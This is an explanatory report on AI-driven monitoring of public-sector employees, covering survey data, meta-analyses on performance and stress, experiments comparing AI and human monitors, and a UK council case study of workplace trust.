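# AI monitoring of public employees and its effects on trust and conduct

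## What is AI-driven monitoring of public employees?

Governments, like other employers, check whether their staff turn up and do their work. Over the past few decades, public agencies have moved much of this checking into software, which can log when an official signs in, how long a phone call lasts, which files a person opens and where an agency car has been. Monitoring is a neutral term for any systematic recording or assessment of employees' work or behaviour. Researchers call it electronic performance monitoring when an employer uses technology to observe, record and analyse information about how someone works. Much of this technology contains no artificial intelligence. A card reader that records the time, or a screen that turns a number red once a call passes 15 minutes, follows a rule that a person wrote.

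Monitoring is AI-driven when a trained model, rather than a fixed rule, classifies, scores or summarises what staff do or say. Developers train such a model on many examples, from which it learns patterns that nobody wrote down. Employers can use large language models, the recent kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read emails or grade phone calls.

Monitoring products often combine ordinary software with trained models. *Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, describes Teramind, an American program with customers in Australia. Teramind can alert a supervisor when a worker opens a job-listing site, which requires little more than a list of websites. It can also flag an email with "angry" sentiment, which requires either a crude list of words or a language model.

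Unions and privacy campaigners call the intrusive forms of monitoring "surveillance", a term Australian statutes also use. According to the Victorian Government's *Workplace Surveillance*, a committee of the Victorian parliament received more than 40 submissions on the subject and concluded in May 2025 that workers increasingly face surveillance and that state law must keep pace.

### Collecting, inferring, acting

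With every monitoring system, from a punch clock to a language model, the employer collects data about staff, draws an inference from the data, and acts on the inference.

Farthing and colleagues sort the data-collection tools on the Australian market by what they record. The table uses their categories and adds where a trained model may be used.

| What the tool records | Typical tools | Where a trained model may enter |
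|---|---|---|
| Activity on computers and online | Keystroke logging, screen capture, web filtering, email and chat monitoring | Judging the tone or subject of messages |
| Location, movement and breaks | GPS in vehicles and phones, desk sensors, wearable trackers | Scoring driving, picking out unusual patterns |
| Speech | Call recording, audio from laptops or wearables | Turning speech into text, then rating the text |
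| Images | CCTV, webcams, body cameras | Recognising people and objects, following movement |
| Biometrics | Fingerprint, retina and face scans, wearable neurotechnology | Matching a face to a stored image |
| Emotion, attention and physical state | Smartwatches, software that reads faces, voices or messages | Most of the work, since the tool has to guess at a state of mind |

Collecting data can be highly intrusive even without AI. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Safetrac, a private compliance-training company in Victoria, had installed Teramind on the laptops of staff who worked from home. Supervisors could switch on the microphones. Over two months the laptops recorded for up to ten hours a day and picked up any sound nearby.

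The inference can come from a fixed rule ("mark the worker as away after ten idle minutes"), from a manager who looks at a dashboard, or from a trained model. A dashboard displays each person's numbers, often beside those of colleagues, and the manager decides what they mean. Action may follow, such as a coaching session, a changed roster or a warning. Researchers use the term algorithmic management when software itself allocates work, sets targets, appraises staff or disciplines them. This can happen with or without AI, because a fixed rule can cut someone's shifts just as a model can.

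### One case worker's day, twice

An imagined case worker at a state housing agency answers about 25 calls a day, or roughly 500 a month, and her agency monitors her with a rule-based dashboard. She swipes in at 8:58 but signs in to the phone system at 9:03, so the dashboard counts one late start. At eleven, a tenant facing eviction calls in tears, and the call takes 34 minutes. The dashboard shows it in red, as it does every call over 15 minutes, but the system doesn't assess whether she handled it well. In the afternoon, her supervisor picks one recording, listens to it and fills in a score sheet. When the supervisor asks about the red call, both can see which rule flagged it, and the case worker can explain what happened.

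Suppose the agency now adds a language model. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes how call centres use them. The model receives a call transcript and a list of questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and answers each with yes or no. The systems tested in the paper also gave a confidence figure from 0 to 100 and written coaching notes. At the agency, software transcribes all 25 of the case worker's calls, and the model grades them overnight. It marks the eviction call "no" on empathy and suggests that she listen more. Her supervisor, who has not heard the call, reads the note the next morning and books a coaching session.

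The most obvious change is the number of calls reviewed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report that manual review typically covers under 5 percent of calls, so a supervisor would hear fewer than 25 of the case worker's 500 calls in a month, while the model grades all 500. Staff might prefer this, because a score based on a few calls depends on which ones the supervisor happened to pick, and human reviewers are inconsistent and have biases of their own. But if an agency uses one model, any fault in it affects everyone the model grades, whereas a harsh supervisor affects only one team.

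The model also assesses qualities that a timer cannot measure, such as warmth, attitude or intent. A much-repeated example comes from Australia's Finance Sector Union, whose members mostly work for private banks and insurers. In the union's story, a member remarked on a recorded call that "unfortunately it's been really rainy lately", and the AI tool suggested that the conversation was negative. The Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance* recounts the version that reached a federal parliamentary committee, in which the customer mentions the weather. The story is second-hand and its details vary. A tool that rates a conversation as negative because of one word also behaves more like a word list than a current language model, which would take the rest of the sentence into account.

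Mayilvaghanan and colleagues provide better evidence on language models. They took 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and altered details that should not affect the grade, such as the agent's name, a mention of a screen reader, the degree of politeness, or a note of the agent's past scores. A second model checked that each rewritten transcript kept its meaning, and 18 language models then graded both versions. The share of pairs in which the yes-or-no verdict reversed, which they call the counterfactual flip rate, ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 percent. At those rates, between 27 and 65 of the verdicts on any one question across the case worker's 500 calls would depend on an irrelevant detail. Information about past performance caused the most reversals, with flip rates of up to 16.4 percent, so an agency that shows the model last month's scores may find that they influence the new ones. Larger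 models did better, but instructions to be fair helped only modestly. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a call-centre quality company, which gives them access to real calls and a commercial interest in the subject.

Anyone can look up a 15-minute threshold, but a language model's reasons are also harder to inspect. The model will write out a reason when asked, but that text is more output, not a record of the calculation behind the verdict. The case worker can dispute the note on her eviction call, and her supervisor can listen to the recording and overrule it, but neither can find the line in the system that caused the error.

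Public agencies such as Centrelink also run call centres, and some staff already describe tools of this sort. One anonymous member told a Victorian public-sector union that their employer used "sentient analysis" (presumably sentiment analysis) to pick out staff for "intense coaching and monitoring".

### What employers say it is for

Employers tend to give the same reasons for monitoring. *Surveillance Creep* lists productivity, training, conduct and discipline, health and safety, legal compliance, cyber security and the protection of property. The Victorian inquiry also heard of monitoring to detect fraud and theft, according to the Mondaq commentary *Victorian government backs landmark workplace surveillance reforms*.

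Some of these reasons matter more in government. A benefits office pays out public money, and a log of who approved which payment lets an auditor trace fraud. A log of who opened which file lets the agency catch an employee who looks up a neighbour or a former partner. Ordinary logging is enough for both. A trained model becomes useful when the agency wants to find a few unusual patterns among millions of entries.

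Employers also come to use monitoring tools for new purposes, which critics call purpose creep. *Inquiry into Workplace Surveillance* (2024), the Community and Public Sector Union's submission to the Victorian inquiry, gives two public-sector examples, neither of which needs AI. Corrections Victoria introduced vehicle tracking in 2010 to follow prisoners under escort, but it also tracks the officers who drive them. Cameras in prisons and youth justice centres are there for security, but managers may also use the footage to assess performance and investigate misconduct if they have told staff about the cameras.

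The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents unions in the state, proposed three categories for these uses to the federal committee. It accepts monitoring of processes if the data can't be tied to a particular worker. It considers monitoring of a team's or person's performance good if managers use it to train and bad if they use it to punish. It rejects monitoring that infers things about the person, such as their health, private life or attitude to management. A model that grades empathy belongs partly to each of the last two categories, because it appraises performance by guessing at attitude.

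Australian workers made a similar distinction in a 2026 Talbot Mills Research poll funded by the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. Farthing and colleagues report that 69 percent found monitoring acceptable to protect company property, 68 percent for health and safety and 65 percent for training. Support fell to 44 percent for tracking productivity and 39 percent for managing behaviour. Asked to choose, 52 percent called technological monitoring of workers a fundamental breach of trust and privacy, while 38 percent said employers were within their rights. Audio recording worried 72 percent, emotion recognition 70 percent and automated timesheets 48 percent.

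Participants in June 2026 focus groups expressed the same unease, according to Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026). They were comfortable with AI as a tool for their own work, but not with its use for monitoring. Many said that agreeing to monitoring in order to keep a job was not a free choice. Participants broadly agreed that recording sound inside people's homes should stay off-limits even if staff sign a consent form.

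### How government differs from other employers

A private firm may manage its staff much as it likes within the limits of contracts and employment law. A public agency needs legal authority for what it does, and people can often ask a court or tribunal to review decisions that affect them. Privacy law may also be stricter for public agencies. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), Victoria's Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014 applies only to public sector organisations, so it covers a housing department but not a supermarket.

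Public servants must be impartial, which means serving whichever party governs and treating citizens on the merits of their case. An agency has good reason to check that officials do not favour friends. But a tool that infers attitudes from messages could give a government a record of what its officials think of it. Call grading carries a less obvious risk, because case workers often have to refuse people, and a model that scores agreeable conversations highly might discourage them from giving the plain "no" that the rules require.

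Monitoring data in a public agency are government records, so people can request them under freedom of information laws, subject to exemptions for matters such as personal privacy. A journalist might ask for an agency's call-quality statistics, and a tenant for the recording of her own call. The recordings also contain what citizens had to disclose to get help, including debts, illness and violence at home. A member who works in child protection raised this concern about confidentiality in the Community and Public Sector Union's survey.

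An official who finds wrongdoing by the state may need to report the same organisation that logs her emails and phone calls. The Australia Institute (2026), a think tank, found that 84 percent of Australians supported a whistleblower protection authority in March 2026. In its 2021 poll, 71 percent wanted stronger protection for public servants who speak out. The questions were about legal protection, not monitoring.

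### How common it is

Nobody appears to have a reliable count of public employees under AI-driven monitoring, in Australia or anywhere else. The best figures on monitoring of any kind come from the European Union. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey by the European Commission's research service, which reached a random sample of 70,316 people across all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those in work, 37 percent said their employer digitally tracked their hours and 36 percent their entry and exit. Far fewer reported monitoring of internet use (14 percent), calls or emails (12 percent) or computer use such as keystrokes (11 percent). For 24 percent, software allocated their working time. Only about half said their employer had told them about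 the monitoring.

In the European data, public administration, finance and information technology stand out for monitoring computers, calls and internet use. Public administration is near the average for cameras and location tracking, which the researchers attribute to a small share of police, firefighters and similar staff. An earlier survey covered only Germany and Spain. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that 10 to 20 percent of clerks and machine operators in a group of sectors that includes public administration are under digital monitoring and algorithmic management. The share is higher among people who work away from the employer's premises.

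Neither survey shows how much of this monitoring uses AI. In the larger one, the researchers asked about AI tools that workers use themselves, and they note that staff may not know about AI systems their employer runs.

Australian figures are patchier, and most come from organisations with an interest in the results. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, found in 2021 that 91 percent of the employers it surveyed used software to track remote workers' locations. Capterra, a website that lists software for buyers, found in 2020 that 59 percent of business leaders used monitoring tools. The federal committee cites "various surveys" for an estimate that 60 to 70 percent of workplaces use digital surveillance.

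Workers report much less monitoring. In the Minderoo Foundation's poll of more than 2,000 Australians, 43 percent knew that some employers use technology, including AI, to monitor staff, but only 9 percent knew of it in their own workplace. The 9 percent may be low partly because some respondents had no paid work. Talbot Mills ran the poll and also the January 2026 online survey of 2,010 adults used in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The two appear to be the same survey, though neither publication says so. Only 1,336 of those 2,010 adults had paid work, so if the 9 percent is a share of all adults, the figure among workers would be closer to 13 or 14 percent.

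In a second poll from the same month, Redbridge surveyed 1,507 workers in New South Wales, and 29 percent said that AI monitored them, according to the news report *New Poll Reveals Rising Worker Anxiety About AI*. Unions NSW's *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that 69 percent wanted tougher regulation of AI at work. Unions NSW published the poll while the state and federal governments were pressing for new rules. The monitoring question covered only AI, so it was narrower than the Minderoo Foundation's, yet three times as many people said yes. This suggests that wording and samples affected the results, and that many respondents cannot tell an AI system from ordinary software.

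There is little data on Australian public employees beyond unions' surveys of their own members. In a 2024 survey of 455 people in Victoria by the National Tertiary Education Union, whose members mostly work at public universities, 53 percent reported surveillance. The Community and Public Sector Union surveyed its Victorian members in February 2024, and 22 percent of the 487 respondents, or about 107 people, said that AI monitoring was operating in their workplace. The true share could well be lower, because members who worry about AI had more reason to reply. It could also be higher, because many respondents did not know what their agency used. Thirty-eight percent were unsure whether their workplace used AI for any purpose, and only 8 percent said their department or division had officially announced its use.

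## Does monitoring make people work better?

Research offers weak support for the idea that staff work or behave better if someone can check on them, though most of the reasons employers give for monitoring assume it. On average, monitoring alone makes little measurable difference to performance, and monitored staff tend to report slightly more stress. Results vary widely between workplaces, and few of the studies took place in government.

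### Why it might help, and why it might not

Economists often approach the question through agency theory. An employer can't see how hard an employee is trying, and if the pay is the same either way, the employee has some reason to take it easy. Monitoring gives the employer more information about effort, as Siegel, König and Lazar explain in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (2022). This makes slacking riskier and lets the employer reward people who work hard. Monitoring may also help staff who never slack. A call-taker who learns the same afternoon that she gave out the wrong form number can get it right the next day, instead of repeating the mistake until her annual review.

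Psychologists have reasons to expect monitoring to make people work worse. According to a long-standing theory of work stress, demanding jobs do the most harm when people have little control over how they do them. Monitoring can raise the demands and reduce the control. The case worker at the imagined housing agency may want to stay on the line with a tenant facing eviction, but she can see the timer turning red. Staff may also take monitoring as a sign of distrust and put in less effort. They may focus on what the system counts and neglect the rest, which a later section examines. Or they may get used to being watched and go back to working as they did before.

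Monitoring can improve some people's work and worsen other people's, even in the same office. König (2024), a psychologist at Saarland University and one of Siegel's co-authors, writes in a review of the field, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, that the overall effect on performance looks neutral, but that opposing effects may be cancelling each other out.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) is the largest meta-analysis on this subject. It averages results from 94 independent samples, giving larger samples more weight, and covers 23,461 people, including call-centre staff, office workers, police on patrol and laboratory volunteers. The researchers found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it raises stress whatever form it takes.

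The team's earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. The team set nine inclusion criteria before searching, and looked for unpublished theses and conference papers as well as journal articles, since studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. They estimated the effect of monitoring from studies that compared monitored people with unmonitored people, then separately analyzed studies that compared different ways of monitoring to see which features matter. They reported a result only when it drew on at least three samples.

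Siegel and his colleagues analysed 63 studies containing 70 independent samples. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and accepted studies in English or German that measured job satisfaction, stress, performance or counterproductive work behaviour, which means deliberate breaches of an organisation's norms, such as wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague. A study qualified if its researchers had introduced monitoring for some people, compared groups with and without it, or asked workers how much of it they experienced. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on separate studies.

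Both teams report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Zero means that monitoring and the outcome have no straight-line relationship. The table gives each average with its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For Siegel and colleagues' averages, the last column shows how often the monitored worker would have the higher score in 100 random pairs of one monitored and one unmonitored worker. If monitoring made no difference, that number would be about 50. The conversion assumes two equally large groups and scores that follow a bell curve.

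| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues | Pairs in 100 where the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, all kinds | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49 |
| Performance of core tasks | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | no separate estimate | n/a |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 44 |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 56 |
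| Counterproductive behaviour | no estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 55 |

These studies offer little evidence that monitoring raises output. The best result for monitoring in the table is the small gain on core tasks in the 2020 version, but the larger 2023 paper no longer found evidence of a gain. The 2020 version also suggests that the effect varies between settings. It estimates that the true correlation between monitoring and performance falls between −0.18 and 0.28 in 80 percent of cases, a range from a modest loss to a modest gain. Kalischko and Riedl (2021) also found mixed results in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, where they counted nine studies that reported better performance under monitoring, four that reported worse and seven that reported no effect.

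The stress finding is more consistent, but its cause is uncertain. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. Laboratory tasks may be too short and unimportant to cause stress, in which case the workplace figure is the better guide. But most of the workplace studies compared people who were already in different jobs, and employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely. The same uncertainty applies to a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, in which those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. It applies even more to counterproductive behaviour, where only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. Monitoring may provoke misconduct, or employers may install it where misconduct is already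 a problem.

Six extra pairs in a hundred is a difference too small for a supervisor to notice. Siegel and colleagues argue that it still matters because people may be monitored for hours a day over many years. That argument is reasonable, but few of the studies followed anyone long enough to test it.

### Which features matter

The 2020 version of the Ravid meta-analysis gives the fullest account of how the design of monitoring changes its effects. Transparency, meaning how much staff know about what the employer records and why, was associated with better attitudes to work in general (0.24, interval 0.10 to 0.39) and higher job satisfaction (0.38, interval 0.05 to 0.71). Staff also had better attitudes when they had some control over how and when they were monitored (0.24, interval 0.12 to 0.36). The estimate for transparency and performance was 0.10, with an interval that included zero,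 so these results do not show that transparency improves performance.

More invasive monitoring, which tracks more about people or leaves them less control, was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17, interval −0.25 to −0.08) and a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22). It was also associated with lower performance (−0.22), but that estimate comes from only six samples and its interval, −0.42 to −0.01, almost reaches zero. These studies don't support expecting employees to do more work if an employer adds keystroke logging to a system that already counts completed cases.

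The purpose that employers gave seemed to matter too. The correlation between monitoring and core-task performance was 0.08 when employers presented monitoring as a way to appraise performance or prevent losses, 0.20 when they presented it as administrative or for safety, and −0.05, not statistically different from zero, when they gave no reason. Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences between purposes in their own set of studies, so the pattern may not hold up. Stress rose under every purpose that enough studies had tested. None of the studies of monitoring for staff development had measured stress, though that is where one would most expect it to fall.

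Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a much stronger link with stress when the system gave feedback (0.27) than when it did not (−0.02), although managers usually think of feedback as the helpful part of monitoring. Job satisfaction also fell further with feedback (−0.31 against −0.10). However, these comparisons included only two to four samples without feedback, all from laboratories, while most samples with feedback came from workplaces. The difference in setting may explain most of the contrast.

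### When people think an AI is judging them

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. The technology in them mostly counted, timed or recorded, so the averages are weak evidence about AI-driven monitoring. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested AI-driven monitoring directly in four experiments at Cornell University, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*.

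In two experiments, students met on Zoom and thought up ideas for a theme park, first as a group and then alone. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others that an AI would. After three minutes, every group received a message saying that it was not producing enough ideas. In the first experiment, with 157 students, those told that an AI was monitoring them later produced an average of 6.1 ideas alone, compared with 8.4 for those told that the monitor was human. When invited to comment, 25 of the 81 students in the AI condition criticised the monitoring, compared with 5 of the 76 in the human condition.

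The comparison was flawed because the human monitor spoke to the students and then left the room, while the "AI" sent a written message and stayed in the meeting. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 students and made the two conditions match. The gap narrowed but remained, with students producing an average of 6.2 ideas under the supposed AI and 7.7 under the human. Students under the supposed AI also felt less autonomy, rating it 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for the others. This difference did not statistically explain why they produced fewer ideas, so the reason for the drop is still unclear.

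In another experiment, 107 people recalled one occasion when an AI had monitored them and one when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI and a stronger wish to resist, for instance by avoiding the monitoring or trying to game it.

In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm and were slightly more inclined to quit, although the difference in quitting fell just short of statistical significance. When the purpose was to give them feedback for their development, the algorithm no longer had these disadvantages. The wish to quit an algorithm-monitored job was 5.2 on the seven-point scale when the purpose was evaluation and 4.3 when it was development. A later section discusses whether public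 agencies can persuade staff that monitoring is developmental.

These experiments measured reactions to the idea of an AI monitor. The "AI Technology Feed" in the Zoom meetings was an account the researchers created, and students in both conditions received the same kind of discouraging message. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test what a good model might add, such as specific advice on a particular call. The experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they can't show whether an AI monitor is better or worse than none.

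Scientific American reports that in 2026 Burger King announced an AI chatbot for staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Few experiments have given such feedback to some staff and withheld it from others, and much of the recent research relies on surveys. For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers in three waves. They argue that workers' responses depend heavily on whether they think the system takes their behaviour out of context. A case worker would have the same complaint if an AI scored a long call without accounting for the eviction the caller was facing.

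### Police body cameras

Body cameras are the most closely studied form of monitoring in public employment. They involve AI only if an agency uses software to analyse the footage. They are a demanding test of whether people behave better when watched, because the stakes are high and both the officer and the member of the public know about the camera.

König told Scientific American that workers may briefly improve under monitoring but tend to return to their routines. He also sees growing evidence that body cameras make no significant long-term difference to how police or the public behave. However, *Workplace violence and body-worn camera use among emergency medical technicians* (2026), a survey of South Korean ambulance crews, summarises trials and reviews which suggest that cameras can reduce complaints and some kinds of violence against officers, depending on how and where police use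 them. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* (2026), the plan for a randomised trial, describes the evidence as inconclusive and drawn mostly from police in the United States.

Complaints could fall because officers behave better, but also because people with weak cases decide not to complain once footage exists. The second change would help officers without changing their conduct. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, found that staff on mental health wards often felt safer because footage could clear them of false accusations, and that those who wore the cameras viewed them more favourably than colleagues who did not. Only four papers covered the subject, and two were of low quality.

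### The case that monitoring works

Researchers who find benefits can argue that an overall average is the wrong test because it mixes well-designed systems with pointless ones. Monitoring that leads to prompt, useful feedback may improve performance even if monitoring in general does not. Carroll (2006), a meta-analysis limited to electronic monitoring used to give feedback, found that more such monitoring was associated with better performance. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance* reports two field studies. In the first, which followed employees over time, call quality was higher when less time passed between assessments.

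Laboratory studies may also miss gains that come from deterring shirking, because a student volunteer has little reason to shirk in a five-minute task. Siegel and colleagues' figures offer slight support for this. The correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04 in workplaces and −0.03 in laboratories, though both intervals include zero.

The most striking figure cited by advocates of monitoring comes from an experiment with freelancers on the online platform Upwork. According to Scientific American, the output of top performers fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why. When they were told this was a reward for excellent work, their output did not fall. They could switch off the software in both cases, so their understanding of the change must have accounted for much of the difference.

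Safety may be the strongest reason for monitoring. An Australian mining company found that brainwave-tracking headbands helped to cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* (2025), a study of truck drivers, 33 participants discussed how electronic monitors and work diaries could help them rest and comply with the rules, and none raised privacy as a concern. However, Scientific American cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more.

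Advocates of monitoring concede a good deal to its critics in their own advice. Tomczak (2017) recommends that employers tell staff about monitoring, restrict it to work and use it for learning instead of deterrence. On that view, monitoring helps under conditions that employers have to create, which is harder than buying the software.

### What carries over to government

Of the 32 samples behind Siegel and colleagues' estimate for performance, 24 came from laboratories. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another, students folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. Most of the workplace studies took place in call centres, where the work is standardised and employers had long measured it. These findings probably apply best to public contact centres such as Centrelink's, which do similar work with similar tools.

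These findings apply less well to a child protection officer, a policy adviser or an inspector. Testing whether monitoring improves performance requires a good measure of performance, and much government work lacks one. The value of a call about an eviction depends on whether the tenant got accurate advice and kept her home. The agency may learn that months later or never, but it has the length of the call the same night. A study that relied on call length could record an improvement when the service had become worse.

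Difficult work also seems to benefit less from monitoring. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which harder tasks weakened the effect of monitoring on performance, so gains on simple, repetitive tasks are a poor guide to gains on work that depends on judgement. An agency might reasonably expect some benefit from giving prompt feedback to staff who process standard forms, but should expect less from the same system in a team that handles contested cases.

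The findings on stress probably apply to public employees better than those on output do, since researchers can ask a public servant about strain just as they ask a bank employee, without first defining good work. Public employees may even react more strongly to monitoring, because many already deal with distressed or angry people. No large study has tested this.

An agency can gather better evidence from its own offices than from studies done elsewhere. It can introduce a monitoring system in a few randomly chosen offices at a time and compare them with offices that don't have it yet. Corrected decisions, successful appeals, sick leave and resignations would be more useful measures than call times, provided the agency chooses them before the software is installed.

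## What does monitoring do to trust between staff and managers?

Monitoring can raise or lower trust between staff and managers, and what managers do with the data seems to matter more than the software that collects them. Interviews at one British council give the fullest account of how monitoring affects trust in government. Surveys of larger groups have found conflicting overall effects, and most cannot show whether monitoring caused the distrust they found.

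### What trust means

Much of the research uses a model of trust that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions because you expect that person to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In the model, that willingness depends on how you judge the person's ability (their skill and competence), benevolence (how much they want to do you good) and integrity (whether they keep to principles you accept).

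Suppose the case worker at the imagined housing agency realises that she gave a tenant the wrong date for a hearing. Nobody else has noticed, so telling her supervisor makes her vulnerable. She is more likely to tell him if she thinks he will understand how the mistake happened, wants her to do well, and will keep his promise not to punish honest errors.

The last part of the definition implies that trust matters most where people cannot check. A supervisor who can replay every call has little need to trust the case worker's account of it, so monitoring can make trust less necessary without changing how much trust there is.

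Trust between staff and managers includes managers' trust in their staff, staff's trust in their managers, and how far staff think their managers trust them, which researchers call felt trust. Monitoring could damage one of these without damaging another, so it matters which one a study measured.

### One dashboard, two supervisors

Monitoring can build trust when managers use the data to help staff. For example, an agency's dashboard might show that a case worker's average call rose from 11 minutes to 16 in a week. Her supervisor checks what the calls were about and finds that the agency had just sent out a batch of eviction notices, so he gives some of her paperwork to a colleague and tells her why. She sees that he understands the figures and used them to help her. If the agency said when it installed the dashboard that it would use the data to balance workloads, she also has a reason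 to believe its next promise.

Another supervisor might forward the chart and ask the employee to bring the average down. The number is correct and the software is the same, but she now suspects that he doesn't understand the job and looks at her figures only to find fault. If she then hears that the dashboard never shows team leaders' own calls, she will doubt the agency's fairness as well as his.

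### Council Delta

Kayas (2026), in *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance*, used the model to study a UK local authority under the pseudonym Council Delta. The council employs several thousand people and provides services such as housing, education and social care. Kayas interviewed 26 managers and 23 employees, from corporate directors to a library assistant and a waste collector, for 32 to 87 minutes each. Kayas also observed staff meetings and presentations, and read internal strategy papers, guidelines and technical reports.

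Council Delta monitors its staff through ordinary office software. One system manages workflows and records completed tasks. An analytics system adds up performance indicators for each department, team and individual, so managers can see workloads, attendance and how quickly staff respond to the public. The council also tracks targets, deadlines and customer service standards with Microsoft Power Platform, a set of tools for building dashboards and simple apps. Kayas does not describe a trained model in any of these systems. The software counts and compares, and a person decides what the totals mean. One manager in digital systems said the tools escalate anything that looks unusual, but a fixed threshold could do that as easily as a model.

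Staff trusted their managers more when monitoring records protected them. A property maintenance technician liked having a record in case someone questioned the work. Kayas also observed a team leader in human resources using performance data to defend a colleague against an unfair complaint, because the records showed that the colleague had followed procedure. Trust also grew when managers used monitoring to help with workload. A communications assistant's manager saw on the system that the assistant was overloaded and shared out the tasks. A support worker in social care said that trust grows when a manager can see where work is getting stuck and does something about it.

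Trust fell when managers relied on monitoring data without knowing the job. Employees complained that managers judged them on login times or completion rates, and a visitor information assistant doubted any team leader who had to check a dashboard before deciding. A planning officer had seen people "pulled up because of one bad week", although the council described the monitoring as learning and support.

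Secrecy and favouritism did further damage. An education welfare officer said that nobody had clearly explained why the council tracked certain data or how it used them. A senior executive in finance was concerned that the council had introduced Power Platform to monitor performance without explaining it. These complaints fit Ravid and colleagues' finding, across many workplaces, that transparency is associated with better attitudes to work. The planning officer said that what really annoyed people was monitoring that covered some teams and not others, or that exempted senior managers.

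The same person could also react in both ways. A family support worker felt safe because the system would show that they had followed the right steps, but thought that managers who judged staff by numbers without understanding the job did not know what they were doing. Employees cannot know in advance whether a log will clear them or misrepresent them.

A community engagement officer found their line manager easier to believe because the manager had explained at the start what the reporting tools tracked and why. But the officer still found it hard to feel trusted by a council that tracked everything.

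### When the employer talks about trust

In its strategy, Council Delta promises to use data openly and keep performance monitoring supportive. A finance director told Kayas that the council trusts its people but needs tools to show that this trust is well placed. Kayas describes this as using trust as a "governance logic", in which the organisation justifies its systems in terms of trust and asks people to have confidence in its procedures. A transport director said the records create trust in the process because nobody has to rely on someone's word.

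Confidence in the accuracy of monitoring records is useful, since a shared record makes it harder for a manager to favour friends. But it differs from trust as Mayer and his co-authors define it, because an employee can believe the log is accurate and still expect the manager who reads it to use it unfairly. Similarly, an employer that needs weekly data to confirm its trust in staff is relying more on the data than on the staff.

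One interviewee at the council said that repeated assurances that monitoring was about trust felt "like a script". Kayas attributes this remark to an employee, but the participant number beside it belongs to a corporate director who elsewhere praises the council's records, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Some managers were uneasy too. A customer services team leader had instructions to build trust with staff and also to report on everyone's figures every week.

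Others stopped objecting. A benefits assessment worker was sceptical at first but came to see the language as normal. Managers could easily mistake that for trust, because a worker who has given up complaining looks much the same as one who is content.

Kayas's study is good evidence of how monitoring can change trust, but it can't show how often it does. It does not report how many of the 49 interviewees, who were chosen to cover a range of roles, held each view. Kayas looked for ability, benevolence and integrity from the outset, so it is less surprising that the answers fitted those categories. The study has no interviews from before the council introduced its tools. Kayas found no sign that people censored themselves, but staff who distrusted the council most had the least reason to volunteer for a study it had approved.

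Little of the study is directly about AI, but it suggests that a language model grading calls would make a manager's position harder. Council Delta's managers could earn trust by explaining what a figure meant. A supervisor who has to defend an empathy score but cannot explain where it came from may look incompetent or evasive, even if the score is right.

### What surveys have found

Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015), in *Electronic monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*, analysed a 2012 survey of 500 Australian employees. Those who reported more monitoring trusted management less, but only among manual workers. Bernstrøm and Svare (2017), in *Significance of Monitoring and Control for Employees’ Felt Trust, Motivation, and Mastery*, analysed a random sample of 3,015 Norwegian employees. Employees who reported more monitoring felt less trusted, while those with more control over decisions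 felt more trusted. Employees who felt trusted were also more motivated by the work itself and had a stronger sense of mastering it. Neither survey was specific to government.

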